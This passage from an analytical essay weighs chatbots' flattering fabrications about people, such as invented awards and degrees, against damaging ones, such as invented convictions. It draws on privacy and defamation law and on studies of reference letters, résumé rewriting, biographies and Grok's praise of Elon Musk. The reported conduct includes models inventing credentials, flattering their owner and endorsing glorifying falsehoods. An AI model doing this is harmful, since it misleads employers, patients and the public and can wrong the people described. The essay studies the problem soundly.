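A model that states Marsh's award as fact fails the honesty standard in the same way as one that states her conviction as fact, because neither answer is marked as a guess. Only the harm standard separates the two. Testing a model on both values would therefore take two measurements, and the honesty measurement could reasonably count every fabrication alike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that the five values frequently conflict, so a good result on one would not guarantee a good result on another.

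Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules. The constitution asks Claude to avoid even white lies, which rules out deliberate flattery. But a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and most fabrications are probably closer to bad guesses, so a rule against lying does not settle how to count them.

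Developers also have a commercial reason to care more about false accusations. In the Model Spec from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the steps needed to achieve its goals. Marsh might sue if a model invented a conviction for her, but she is unlikely to sue if it invented a prize. A plain count of false claims, published by someone outside the company, would at least show whether errors that nobody sues over were also becoming less common.

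### Equal duties and unequal damage

The main weakness of the second position is that breaking equal duties can do unequal damage. Someone who promises to return a pen and to collect a child from school is bound by both promises, but breaking the second is worse. Similarly, OpenAI can owe Schrems an accurate birth date and Holmen an accurate criminal record without the two errors being equally serious.

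The legal rules that come closest to equal treatment confirm this. New York's privacy statute allows damages for "any injuries sustained", and the Restatement's general rule on privacy, which the Technology Liberation Front (2008) reproduces, makes the defendant liable for "the resulting harm". In *Hill*, the jury awarded $50,000 in compensation and $25,000 in punitive damages. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, a New York appeals court upheld the finding that the publisher was liable but ordered a new trial on the amount. The judges thus treated liability and damages as separate questions.

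The GDPR has a similar division between correction and compensation. Schrems can demand a correction without proving that the wrong birth date harmed him, but to get compensation he would have to show damage, which can include distress. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but regulators must consider the gravity of the breach and the damage people suffered when setting the amount.

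Defenders of equal counting can accept all of this and still reply that counting errors and compensating victims are different tasks, and that a factuality score is meant only for the first. A hospital that records every medication error does not claim that a late vitamin tablet is as serious as a fatal overdose. It needs the complete record partly because staff cannot always tell in advance which error will kill someone. Similarly, a wrong birth date might not harm Schrems but might cause a background check to confuse someone else with a criminal.

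The reply works if people use the score only as a record. But people also use benchmark scores to compare models, and developers use them to decide what to improve. If wrong birth years are easier to fix than invented murders, a developer trying to improve its plain count will probably start with the birth years. Hospitals avoid this problem by recording how severe each error is as well as counting the errors. The Irish regulator could do something similar by finding that OpenAI broke the same rule in both of noyb's cases but fining it only over Holmen.

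## The case that flattering fabrications are underrated

Few authors argue outright that false praise deserves more weight than it gets, so the case relies on studies of reference letters, a law about military medals and some arithmetic about complaints. The strongest version is that models may produce false praise often, that the people they praise have little reason to report it, and that it harms somebody else.

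Suppose a chatbot falsely says that Helen Marsh has a physics degree, and a school hires her to teach physics because of it. Her pupils get a teacher who doesn't know the subject, and a real physicist misses out on the job. Only Marsh gains, at least until someone discovers the error and assumes she lied.

The harm can be worse than a lost job. A patient with a rare heart condition might ask a chatbot about a local cardiologist. If the chatbot credits the doctor with specialist training he never had, the patient may trust him and get the wrong treatment. If it invents a malpractice suit instead, the patient will probably find another cardiologist. The false credential is therefore more dangerous for the patient, even though the accusation is worse for the doctor.

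People who lose out in this way have no defamation claim. They also cannot use the GDPR's right to correction, because only Marsh could ask a company to correct the false degree.

### Why complaints undercount false praise

Much of what the public knows about fabrications comes from people who objected to them, such as Mark Walters, Robby Starbuck and Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Someone falsely credited with a prize by a chatbot is less likely to take legal action.

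Suppose that people report one in five damaging errors about themselves and one in 100 flattering ones. If a company receives 50 complaints of each kind, its models have made 250 damaging errors and 5,000 flattering ones, or twenty times as many, but the company might conclude from the complaints that the two are equally common. Even if it received ten times as many complaints about damaging errors as about flattering ones, its models would still have made twice as many flattering errors.

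Nobody appears to have measured the real rates, which depend on how often the subject learns of the error and how often she then complains. Marsh might hear of half the false awards, since interviewers would mention them, and complain about one in 50 of those, which gives the rate of one in 100. She might hear of only a quarter of the false accusations but complain about four in five of those, which gives one in five. So the argument holds even though accusations are better hidden from their victims, provided that people who discover false praise seldom object to it.

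Under-reporting affects estimates of how common false praise is, which is a reason to check random samples of a model's answers instead of relying on complaints. It does not justify giving each false award a higher harm weight, because it doesn't affect estimates of how much harm each one does.

### Invented praise in reference letters

Reference letters are a natural place to look for false praise, because they are supposed to be favourable and their readers act on them. *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation* (Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which directors of American residency programmes, which train new doctors, rated letters 4.2 out of 5 for importance in choosing whom to interview.

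In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023) studied what models add when they write reference letters. They took biographies from Wikipedia and changed the names and pronouns so that each had a male and a female version. They asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, a small open model, to write a letter from each version. Both models are now long out of date. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca produced 4,228.

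To isolate the invented content, Wan and colleagues split each letter into sentences and had another model judge whether the whole biography entailed each one, meaning that the sentence had to be true if the biography was. They counted every sentence that failed this test as hallucinated. That category is broader than fabrication because it included praise that nobody can check, such as a woman being "a joy to work with", as well as a checkable claim that a man had become "a representative for many organizations".

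They then used automatic classifiers to measure the share of sentences that were formal, positive or "agentic". Agentic language presents someone as assertive and inclined to lead, while "communal" language presents them as warm and helpful. With both models, the full letters about men scored higher than those about women on all three measures. The difference in agency was very unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in formality for ChatGPT and positivity for Alpaca were less certain, with p-values of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

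Wan and colleagues compared the invented sentences for each sex with the full letters for that sex. They tested whether the invented sentences scored higher than the letters for men and lower than the letters for women. They did not directly compare the invented sentences for men with those for women.

| Model | Measure | Men: inventions higher than the letters? | Women: inventions lower than the letters? |
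|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Formality | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Positivity | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | Agency | No | Yes |
| Alpaca | Formality | No | Yes |
| Alpaca | Positivity | Yes | No |
| Alpaca | Agency | No | Yes |

The table doesn't clearly support Wan and colleagues' conclusion that the models amplify gender bias when they invent things. Every "no" in it has a p-value of 0.99 or more, which in a one-sided test means the difference was in the opposite direction. So ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were also more positive than the letters they appeared in, and its invented sentences about men were also less agentic. In all six rows, the inventions differed from the letters in the same direction for both sexes. The study is better evidence that the models' inventions were unusually positive about everyone than that the models treated women worse, though p-values don't measure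 how large these differences were.

The 2023 study's agency results also depend on a classifier that was right only 66.49% of the time, according to Wan and Chang's *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024). Wan and Chang built one that was right 91.69% of the time and still found gender gaps in text from GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The models described Black women in particular with less agentic language. Telling a model to avoid bias often increased it. In ChatGPT's reference letters, the instruction nearly eliminated the gender gap but greatly widened the racial one.

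Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-3.5 for recommendation letters. They gave it only a name and a purpose, such as a research position or an award for a kind colleague, so the model had to make up any achievements it mentioned. Nearly all of the 1,400 letters had the same near-maximum score for emotional tone, and the researchers dropped that measure because it hardly varied. Because every prompt requested a recommendation, this does not show that the model favours praise when nobody asks for it. The gender differences were less consistent, with men receiving more agentic language for some prompts and women for others.

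Later models seem to repeat the praise more reliably than the gender gap. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 with 30 pairs of prompts about applicants in orthopaedic surgery, identical except for the applicant's name and pronouns. Agentic words made up 2.15% of the men's letters and 2.11% of the women's, and the letters didn't differ significantly in communal or positive words either. Women's letters contained more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs and words about communication. When every applicant was called Alex, women's letters had more "prosocial" words, such as "loyal". But each analysis tested about 30 categories, so chance alone would probably produce one or two such differences. The average score for emotional tone was about 97 out of 99 for both sexes.

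*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) likewise found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés from several model families. But both studies counted words from fixed lists, and Wan and Chang found that this method classified agency correctly less than half the time. Mao and colleagues also did not separate what ChatGPT-5 invented from what the prompts supplied, so we can't tell from their results how much of the praise was false.

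The pilot study by Snedegar and colleagues suggests how rival applicants could lose out. They had ChatGPT 3.5 write a letter for each of seven applicants to a family medicine programme in West Virginia, using qualifications from the applicant's personal statement. Eight faculty members then rated these letters alongside human ones, without being told that AI had written any of them. The human letters scored 3.63 out of 5 for the stronger applicants and 2.85 for the weaker ones. The AI letters scored 4.13 and 4.17 respectively, so the stronger applicants' advantage disappeared. But the faculty rated the letters, not the applicants, and nobody checked the letters for false claims. Some of the improvement may have come from better writing.

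### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

In November 2025, users of the social network X noticed that its chatbot, Grok, kept praising Elon Musk, who owns xAI, the company that makes Grok. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that Grok called him the greatest person in modern history, rated him smarter than Albert Einstein and predicted that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. According to The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history’s greatest human*, Grok said the basketball player LeBron James was the better athlete, but rated Musk higher in "holistic fitness" because he works 80 to 100 hours a week.

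Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick a model, had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Engadget pointed out that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of a Grok update. When Engadget asked xAI about this, the company replied only "Legacy Media Lies".

Many of the posts soon disappeared. After Musk's statement, Grok still ranked his intelligence among the top ten minds in history, which The Independent called a more muted response. Moore reported for the radio station LBC that by the next day Grok had stopped answering questions comparing Musk with other people. *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that xAI changed Grok's standing instructions to stop it using old posts by Musk, xAI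 or Grok itself as context. If that is right, those posts may have caused some of the praise, and Musk's explanation would be incomplete.

Few of these outputs were strictly fabrications, because nobody can check who would win an imaginary fight. Scores like FActScore are not designed to detect this kind of favouritism. Not every chatbot showed it. Particle.news reports that Gemini rated James fitter and Claude predicted a quick win for Tyson.

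The episode is also an exception to the argument about under-reporting, since Musk publicly disowned the praise. But he did so after it had spread across X and become embarrassing. Users spotted the pattern because Musk is famous and they could compare one another's results. Marsh's award is believable, and nobody is likely to compare results about her.

### Stolen valor

American law has sometimes treated a false claim to an honour as a wrong to other people. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to claim falsely to have received a US military medal, even if the speaker gained nothing by it. In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had won the Medal of Honor. Both claims were false, and prosecutors charged him under the act. They argued that such lies wrong the real recipients, because a medal means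 less if anyone can claim it.

The Supreme Court struck the act down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Justice Kennedy, writing for four of the six, found no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lowered the public's opinion of military medals. He suggested that a public database of recipients could expose false claims without prosecutions. He added that the government may punish lies told to obtain money or a job. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, thought a narrower law might survive, such as one that required proof that the lie caused specific harm or was material, meaning that it could affect a decision.

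Justice Alito's dissent shows how long false honours can go unnoticed. Of 49 people who described themselves as Medal of Honor recipients in a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 had never received it. Investigators who checked 333 people listed in *Who's Who* as holding top military awards could not substantiate about a third of the claims. Humans made these claims, so they aren't evidence of how often models invent honours, but they suggest that false praise can enter respected reference works without anyone objecting.

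In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that applies only to people who fraudulently claim certain medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. Falsely boasting about a medal at a party is no longer a federal crime, but telling the same lie to get a job can be.

Neither law would cover a chatbot's mistake about Marsh, because she did not make the claim herself. But the second law usefully distinguishes a false honour that someone uses to gain something from one that has no practical effect.

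### Praise that changes no decision

Much false praise has no practical effect. A parent who only wants to know who teaches chemistry will do nothing differently because of Marsh's award. False praise could therefore be twenty times as common as false accusations and still do less harm. The earlier calculation had 250 accusations and 5,000 flattering errors. If one in ten accusations changes a decision but only one in 500 flattering errors does, the accusations change 25 decisions and the flattering errors change ten.

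False accusations also harm third parties. If a school rejects Marsh because of an invented conviction, the school and its pupils lose a good teacher. Counting harm to third parties therefore adds weight to both kinds of error, and a false accusation also harms Marsh herself. This harm is a strong reason to give false praise some weight, but usually not more than false blame. The exceptions are cases like the cardiologist's, where trusting the wrong person is much more dangerous than passing over the right one.

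Defenders of the third position can reply that some accusations change no decision either. Frederick Riehl, for example, did not believe ChatGPT's accusations against Walters. The objection therefore supports weighing errors by how people use the answer, so that a false claim counts for more in a background check than in a pub quiz. Whether the claim is flattering or damaging still matters, because that determines who gets hurt and how badly. If a landlord is checking a prospective tenant, an invented eviction could leave the tenant without a home, while an invented record of paying on time could cost the landlord a few months' rent.

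Weighing a fabrication by how the answer will be used is easier in a test than in real life. A tester can state the purpose in the question, but a user who asks "Who is Helen Marsh?" might be a curious parent or a head teacher with a vacancy, and the model often can't tell which.

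## Whether models invent praise more readily than blame

The case for taking false praise more seriously depends on it being common. The ratio used so far, twenty flattering errors for every damaging one, was only an illustration, and real figures are scarce. It is also unclear what to measure, because "inventing praise more readily than blame" can mean two different things.

Suppose a model describes many people and makes 900 favourable claims and 100 unfavourable ones. Ninety of the favourable claims and 20 of the unfavourable ones are false.

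| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 900 | 100 |
| False claims | 90 | 20 |
| Share of these claims that are false | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all 110 fabrications | 82% | 18% |

Someone who collected only the fabrications would find that 82% of them were flattering, and would probably say that the model invents praise more readily than blame. Someone who checked every claim would find that the unfavourable ones were wrong twice as often, and might say the opposite. Both would have counted correctly. Praise dominates the fabrications because the model makes nine times as many favourable claims, which more than makes up for their lower error rate:

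$$\frac{\text{flattering fabrications}}{\text{damaging fabrications}} = \frac{N_f}{N_u} \times \frac{e_f}{e_u}$$

Here *N<sub>f</sub>* and *N<sub>u</sub>* are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable claims, and *e<sub>f</sub>* and *e<sub>u</sub>* are the shares of each that are false. In the example the ratio is 9 × ½, or 4.5 flattering fabrications for every damaging one.

The parent who reads that Helen Marsh has a theft conviction is looking at a single unfavourable claim, so she needs the 20% figure. A developer who wants to know the total harm done by its model's falsehoods needs the counts, 90 and 20. Neither figure shows that the model describes people too favourably. Most public information about a chemistry teacher is probably favourable, so an accurate description might well contain nine favourable claims for every unfavourable one.

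As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that labels models' false biographical claims as flattering or damaging, let alone one that compares the two error rates. Comparing the rates would require sorting and checking true claims as well as false ones. The existing evidence is mostly about what share of fabrications are flattering or damaging, and much of it is indirect.

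### Zuckerman's upgrades

The best-known examples are the "upgrades" that Ethan Zuckerman described in Prospect in 2023. Each time he asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it made the same kinds of error, usually giving him a master's degree from Harvard and sometimes a PhD from MIT. He has taught at both universities but has only a bachelor's degree. ChatGPT also credited some of his friends with MacArthur "genius grants", and several who teach computer science with Nobel prizes, although that field has no Nobel prize.

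A few of the flattering biographies ended with a false report of the subject's early death. Such a report is hard to place on a scale from praise to blame, since it doesn't lower anyone's opinion of the person. It could still harm Marsh as much as a minor accusation, because a school that believed it wouldn't offer Marsh an interview.

Zuckerman mentions no invented crimes or scandals, but his magazine column covers an early version of ChatGPT and gives no counts. His sample was himself and a group of friends, some of them notable academics, whose real biographies already included many degrees and prizes. The column is good evidence that a model can invent praise nobody asked for, but weak evidence about how often it invents anything else.

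### One researcher and 33 biographies

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is a more systematic test. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and checked the answers himself. He knows where he studied and what he has won, so he didn't have to rely on incomplete reference sources. He is also not widely known, which makes him more comparable to Marsh than a head of state would be.

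In his abstract, he mentions 29 models and reports no errors for the whole GPT-5 family, but his full table lists 33 outputs and includes two errors for GPT-5.1. Of those outputs, 13 had no errors. The other 20 had at least 96 in total, ranging from one for Gemini 2.5 Pro to ten or more for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, while Gemini 3 Pro made four.

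Some models may have avoided errors by saying little. Monperrus noted first-person phrases such as "I don't have" in six of the 13 clean outputs. Another model, not included in the table, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. He accepts this reply as correct but counts it as a different kind of failure because it gave no biography.

Monperrus groups the errors by topic, not by whether they are flattering or damaging, but he describes enough of them to sort them roughly. His lists contain 44 errors, counting an error once for each model that made it and ignoring duplicates.

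| Kind of error | Number | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year or hobby | 3 | Neutral |
| Wrong university or research group | 8 | Neutral |
| Details of his degrees and postdoctoral posts | 20 | Neutral |
| Software tools he did not create | 8 | Flattering |
| Awards he did not win | 5 | Flattering |

Of the 44 errors, 13 are flattering and none is damaging. The invented awards came from just three models. Grok 4 called him an ACM Distinguished Scientist, a title from the main professional society for computing, and credited him with best-paper awards. Grok 4, Grok 3 and gpt-oss-20b all credited him with a European Research Council grant. The false credit for software is less conspicuous but can deprive other people of recognition. His former students alone created RepairThemAll, one of the tools attributed to him.

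Sorting the errors involves some judgement. A reader who thinks more highly of McGill than of the Technical University of Darmstadt would count an invented post at McGill as flattering. But no reasonable reader would call any of the 44 errors an accusation. More surprisingly, about 70% of them neither flatter nor damage him, so comparing praise with blame leaves out most of what the models got wrong.

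The absence of accusations is only limited evidence that models rarely invent them. Monperrus describes fewer than half of the errors he counted, and he mentions "false advocacy claims" by GPT-4 without explaining them. Even if the 44 errors were a random sample of errors about many people, finding no accusations among them would be consistent with accusations making up to about 7% of such errors. But all 44 concern one academic, and each model received the request only once. Academic biographies consist largely of degrees, posts and prizes, so those are mostly what a model can get wrong.

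Monperrus also has no known namesakes, which he considers an advantage because every claim is then clearly about him. But this also means that a test on his name cannot produce false accusations that come from confusing two people with the same name. Binns and Edwards mention one such case, in which Jeffrey Battle, known as the "Aerospace Professor", filed a libel suit in the United States after a chatbot attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist who shared his name.

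The results also cannot show whether the models' unfavourable claims were less accurate than their favourable ones, because Monperrus did not count the true claims and there may have been no unfavourable claims about him to check.

### Audits of a memoir and of résumés

Two other studies from 2026 counted unsupported claims about people without labelling their valence. In both, the task itself invited a favourable portrait.

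Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, examined 366 short first-person anecdotes about her life, one for each day of a planned gift book. OpenAI models had written them from a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, without access to her memoirs or other records. Another model then compared each anecdote with those records, and Renze ruled on a few disputed points. The records confirmed 12 anecdotes and contradicted 19. They neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 335, some of which may be true, since few people keep a record of every conversation.

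Renze lists nine recurring themes as false, though one turned out to be true. Three of the other eight are flattering. They claim that she sails the open ocean, had a grander role at the software company Evernote than she did, and gave a conference speech in Antarctica. The rest include children she does not have, a car accident in adulthood and wrong details of her medical treatment. The accident is a misfortune but does not reflect badly on her, and none of the themes accuses her of wrongdoing. Such accusations would be unlikely in a gift book in which every anecdote leads to a lesson.

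Résumés are an even more favourable kind of text. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten made-up résumés to suit particular job advertisements. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade invention. Of 60 improved résumés, 58 contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.80 per résumé. In a smaller run with the newer Claude Fable 5, 18 of 20 did, and the average was 4.65.

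More than half of the problems were new claims with no basis in the original. Others were exaggerations, such as dropping the word "basic" before a skill. Each job advertisement also included a requirement that the candidate did not meet, and in one set of runs Sonnet 4.6 claimed 47% of the time that the candidate met it. Telling the model not to add unsupported facts cut the average number of problems per résumé from 6.80 to 0.92, though half of the résumés still contained at least one.

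Most of these errors would improve a candidate's chances, like the praise ChatGPT invented in reference letters. One such résumé could mislead an employer several times. But people ask for help with a résumé because they want to look better, so the study shows how much false praise a model may add when the task rewards it. It doesn't show whether the same model would err toward praise or blame if an employer simply asked who the candidate was.

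### Agreement with false praise and false blame

Researchers can give a model flattering and damaging falsehoods and compare its reactions, instead of waiting for it to invent them. Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, did this with statements about six world leaders: Emmanuel Macron, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. For each leader, they chose one false or misleading claim that glorified him and one that attacked him, mainly from fact-checking websites. The claims about Putin, for example, were that he rides bears and that he had ordered the destruction of all stocks of COVID-19 vaccine.

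Before showing a model the statements, they told it how favourably it regarded a leader, on a scale from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). They then asked how far it agreed with each statement, without mentioning that any were false. They collected 500 responses at each of the five settings and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the change in agreement for each one-point rise in the preset favourability. If agreement with the story about bears rose from 1 to 3 as favourability rose from 1 to 5, the slope would be 0.5.

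For both GPT-4o and DeepSeek, agreement with false praise rose steeply the more the model was supposed to like a leader. DeepSeek's agreement with false attacks mostly fell as favourability rose, as expected, but it rejected the attacks on Macron and Xi at every setting. GPT-4o's agreement with attacks also fell, but much less steeply, and it agreed with them far less often than with false praise. Chang and colleagues call this tendency to pass on glorifying falsehoods while holding back attacking ones "misinformation valence bias", and attribute it to safety restrictions.

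This is the clearest published evidence that models treat the two kinds of falsehood differently, but it concerns agreeing with falsehoods rather than inventing them. A model that refuses to agree that Xi was under house arrest might still make up a conviction for Marsh, because nobody has given it that claim to assess. The preset attitudes are also artificial, since a parent who asks about Marsh does not first tell the chatbot how much it likes her.

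The comparison also rests on only twelve statements, and some of them are badly matched. The praise for Trump is that he did not really lose the 2020 election, and the attack on Biden is that he stole it through voter fraud, which is nearly the same allegation. The attack on Macron is that his wife is transgender, which would damage him only among people prejudiced against transgender people. With one statement of each kind per leader, a difference in slope could come from the statement's subject, such as vaccines or election fraud, as easily as from whether it praises or attacks.

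### Cheerful imaginary people

Evidence also suggests that models describe people in a positive tone when nobody has asked for praise. Some of it concerns personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people that companies and researchers use to simulate opinion surveys. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues generated about a million personas with six open models.

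The researchers began with realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state based on American census data, without using a model. They then had models add increasing detail in three stages. In the first, a model chose from fixed lists of occupations and education levels. In the second, it filled in open-ended traits such as leisure interests, and in the third, it wrote a free-form description. The instructions asked for realistic and unbiased personas.

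An automatic sentiment tool rated the personas as more positive the more detail the models had supplied, and the free descriptions were clearly the most positive. These often contained words such as "love", "proud" and "community" but few words for hardship. The format may explain part of the increase, because a list of census categories contains few words that a sentiment tool can score. The added detail also made the personas more left-wing, to the point that every American state voted Democratic in one simulation of the 2024 presidential election.

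None of these personas is a fabrication, because an imaginary person has no true biography. But a whole population without setbacks is unrealistic, and a model that fills gaps this way might do the same when it knows little about a real person. It would then invent a teaching award and a happy family for Marsh more often than a dismissal.

In a smaller study, *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) asked seven models to answer 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh, each time as a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a supporter of a certain party. People who belonged to those groups answered the same questions. The researchers scored the answers using a dictionary that rates the happiness of each word from 1 to 9. The models' answers averaged 5.99 and the people's averaged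 5.60. The models used words such as "harmony" and "support" more often than the people did, and "violence", "corruption" and "criticism" less often.

The people's answers were also above the midpoint of 5, so the models' answers differed only in degree. The questions also covered coups, a war and a revolution rather than the lives of individuals. In terms of the earlier formula, a cheerful tone suggests that models make many more favourable claims than unfavourable ones, but tone does not show how often either kind is wrong.

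### Politicians

A model's tone also depends on whom it is describing. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, had chatbots write about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, mostly American, and used another model to rate each text as negative, neutral or positive. On average, the chatbots wrote more positively about people left of centre than about those right of centre. The gap was much smaller in base models, which have had only the first stage of training.

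For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person. The answers varied with the language of the request and where the model was developed. American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

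How favourably a model portrays someone affects the mix of fabrications even if its error rates are the same for everyone. Suppose the model in the opening example portrays a politician harshly, making 500 favourable claims and 500 unfavourable ones. If 10% of the favourable claims and 20% of the unfavourable ones are false, as before, it has invented 50 flattering claims and 100 damaging ones. Two thirds of its fabrications are now damaging, compared with 18% in the original example. A study's result could therefore depend more on whether it asks about teachers or politicians than on the model.

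But an unfavourable description can be accurate, as it would be for a brutal dictator. Buyl and colleagues checked that each description broadly matched the person's Wikipedia summary, mainly to rule out mistaken identity, so the differences they found probably reflect emphasis more than invented facts. Neither study shows that a model invents more crimes for the politicians it describes less warmly.

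### How cases come to light

Most of the best-known examples come from magazine articles and lawsuits, two sources with opposite selection biases. Writers who test a chatbot often begin by asking about themselves and their colleagues. Dupré, in *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They're Littered With Fabrications*, reports that ChatGPT falsely credited the managing editor of the news site Futurism with several awards and a teaching post at Columbia, and Dupré with a place on the Forbes "30 under 30" list. An AI-generated biography of the economist Gary Smith invented a prize and consulting work for the World Bank. He says its only correct statement was that he was a professor at Pomona College.

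These errors make good stories because they are harmless and a little embarrassing. A journalist can joke about an award she never won, but might hesitate to publish a false claim that she had plagiarised, even to deny it. Writers and professors also have the kind of careers for which models invent prizes. A collection of such articles will therefore overrepresent praise and include little about warehouse workers or people with a criminal record. Dull errors, like most of those about Monperrus, are also rarely published.

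Lawsuits overrepresent damaging fabrications, since a libel claim requires a damaging statement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses defamation by language models and cites Robby Starbuck's suit against Meta, which alleged that its model had falsely said he took part in the Capitol riot and was arrested, as well as a mayor who began legal action over a false claim of bribery. Such cases also overrepresent people who can afford a lawyer or have a public platform, so they are not a fair sample of false accusations either.

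Databases of AI incidents have the same bias, because people report incidents that have caused trouble. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to such incidents, has a category called "Defamatory Hallucinations about Real People", a name that would not fit an invented prize. The two records given for this category come from different databases, but both are about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, so counting records would count one false accusation twice.

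Even in a deliberate test, the wording of the question can determine the answer. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that asking ChatGPT what crimes someone has committed sometimes leads it to make one up. GPT-3.5 falsely said that a court had found Lemley, a law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets, though GPT-4 did not. The test for invented lawsuits in *Apertus 1.5* has the same limitation. Both methods are useful for preventing defamation, but they cannot show how often models invent accusations when nobody asks about wrongdoing, just as Takano's résumés cannot show how often models invent praise that nobody requested.

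A neutral request such as "Who is Helen Marsh?" avoids this problem but may produce few unfavourable claims. If only one claim in ten is unfavourable, a researcher who wants 400 of them has to sort about 4,000 claims, and there may be no public source for checking those about private people. Asking about people with known convictions would produce unfavourable claims much faster, but many would be true, and the error rate might not apply to someone like Marsh, who has never been in court.

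## Why some inventions flatter and others accuse

Nobody appears to have tested experimentally why a model invents a prize for one person and a crime for another. Most of the proposed causes come from people who examined errors about themselves, or from lawsuits. Researchers have run experiments on the related question of why a model answers at all when it knows little about someone.

### Who gets a biography

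Most teachers never win an award, but a teacher with an online biography may well have won one, since the award is often the reason someone wrote the biography. Suppose that 5% of all teachers have won an award, but 60% of those with online biographies have. When a model writes a biography of a teacher it knows little about, it will tend to follow the pattern of other teachers' biographies. If it does this for 100 ordinary teachers, it will give about 60 of them an award. Only about 5 of the 100 will have won one, so at least 55 of those awards will be false, even if every biography the model learned from was accurate. The same process would rarely produce a conviction, because school websites and speaker profiles leave convictions out.

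In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, the business writer Josh Bernoff tried to trace inventions like these to their sources. An early version of ChatGPT had answered "Who is Josh Bernoff?" in 142 words that contained, by his count, 14 false claims. A few, such as "well-known", are matters of opinion. The rest include an MBA from Harvard, several bestsellers (he has one) and articles for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times, which have quoted him but do not publish his writing. Bernoff found 105 million web pages containing the words "well-known", "author", "speaker" and "strategic advisor". He concluded that ChatGPT had identified him as an author and filled in the rest from a typical speaker's profile. That is plausible, but he could not see the training text or the model's workings.

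Obituaries may explain why some of these flattering biographies end with a death. They are among the few texts that summarise the whole life of a moderately successful person, and they nearly always praise their subject. One of Bernoff's readers, the public relations executive Gerard Corbett, found that ChatGPT's account of him had him dying in January 2021 and leaving a legacy as a champion of ethics in his profession. ChatGPT apologised when he corrected it, but when he asked again, it gave his dates as 1947 to 2014. Because the two death dates contradict each other, the model was probably not repeating a report of his death. More likely, it had started writing something like an obituary and added a date of death because obituaries usually include one.

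All of this is inference. Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays explains why models get rare facts wrong, but not why some errors flatter and others accuse, since a wrong birthday does neither. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, with obituaries and prize announcements removed for one of them, and compare what each model invents.

### Names that appear next to crimes

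Models also learn which names and events appear together, but they can get wrong who did what. In 2024, when someone asked Microsoft's Copilot who Martin Bernklau was, it described him as a man who had confessed in court to abusing children. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that it also called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. Bernklau is a German journalist who had covered the trials of the people who fit those descriptions. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, he suspects that his decades of reporting from the court in Tübingen caused the error. heise online points out that lawyers and judges could have the same problem.

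Brian Hood's name appears in reports of a bribery scandal because he helped expose it. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) reports that when people asked ChatGPT about his role, it said he had pleaded guilty to bribery and received a prison sentence. Hood, by then the mayor of an Australian shire, heard about the accusation from his constituents (Fortune, 2023). The error fits the association explanation, but a question about someone's role in a scandal already suggests guilt, so it is unclear whether "Who is Brian Hood?" would have produced the same answer.

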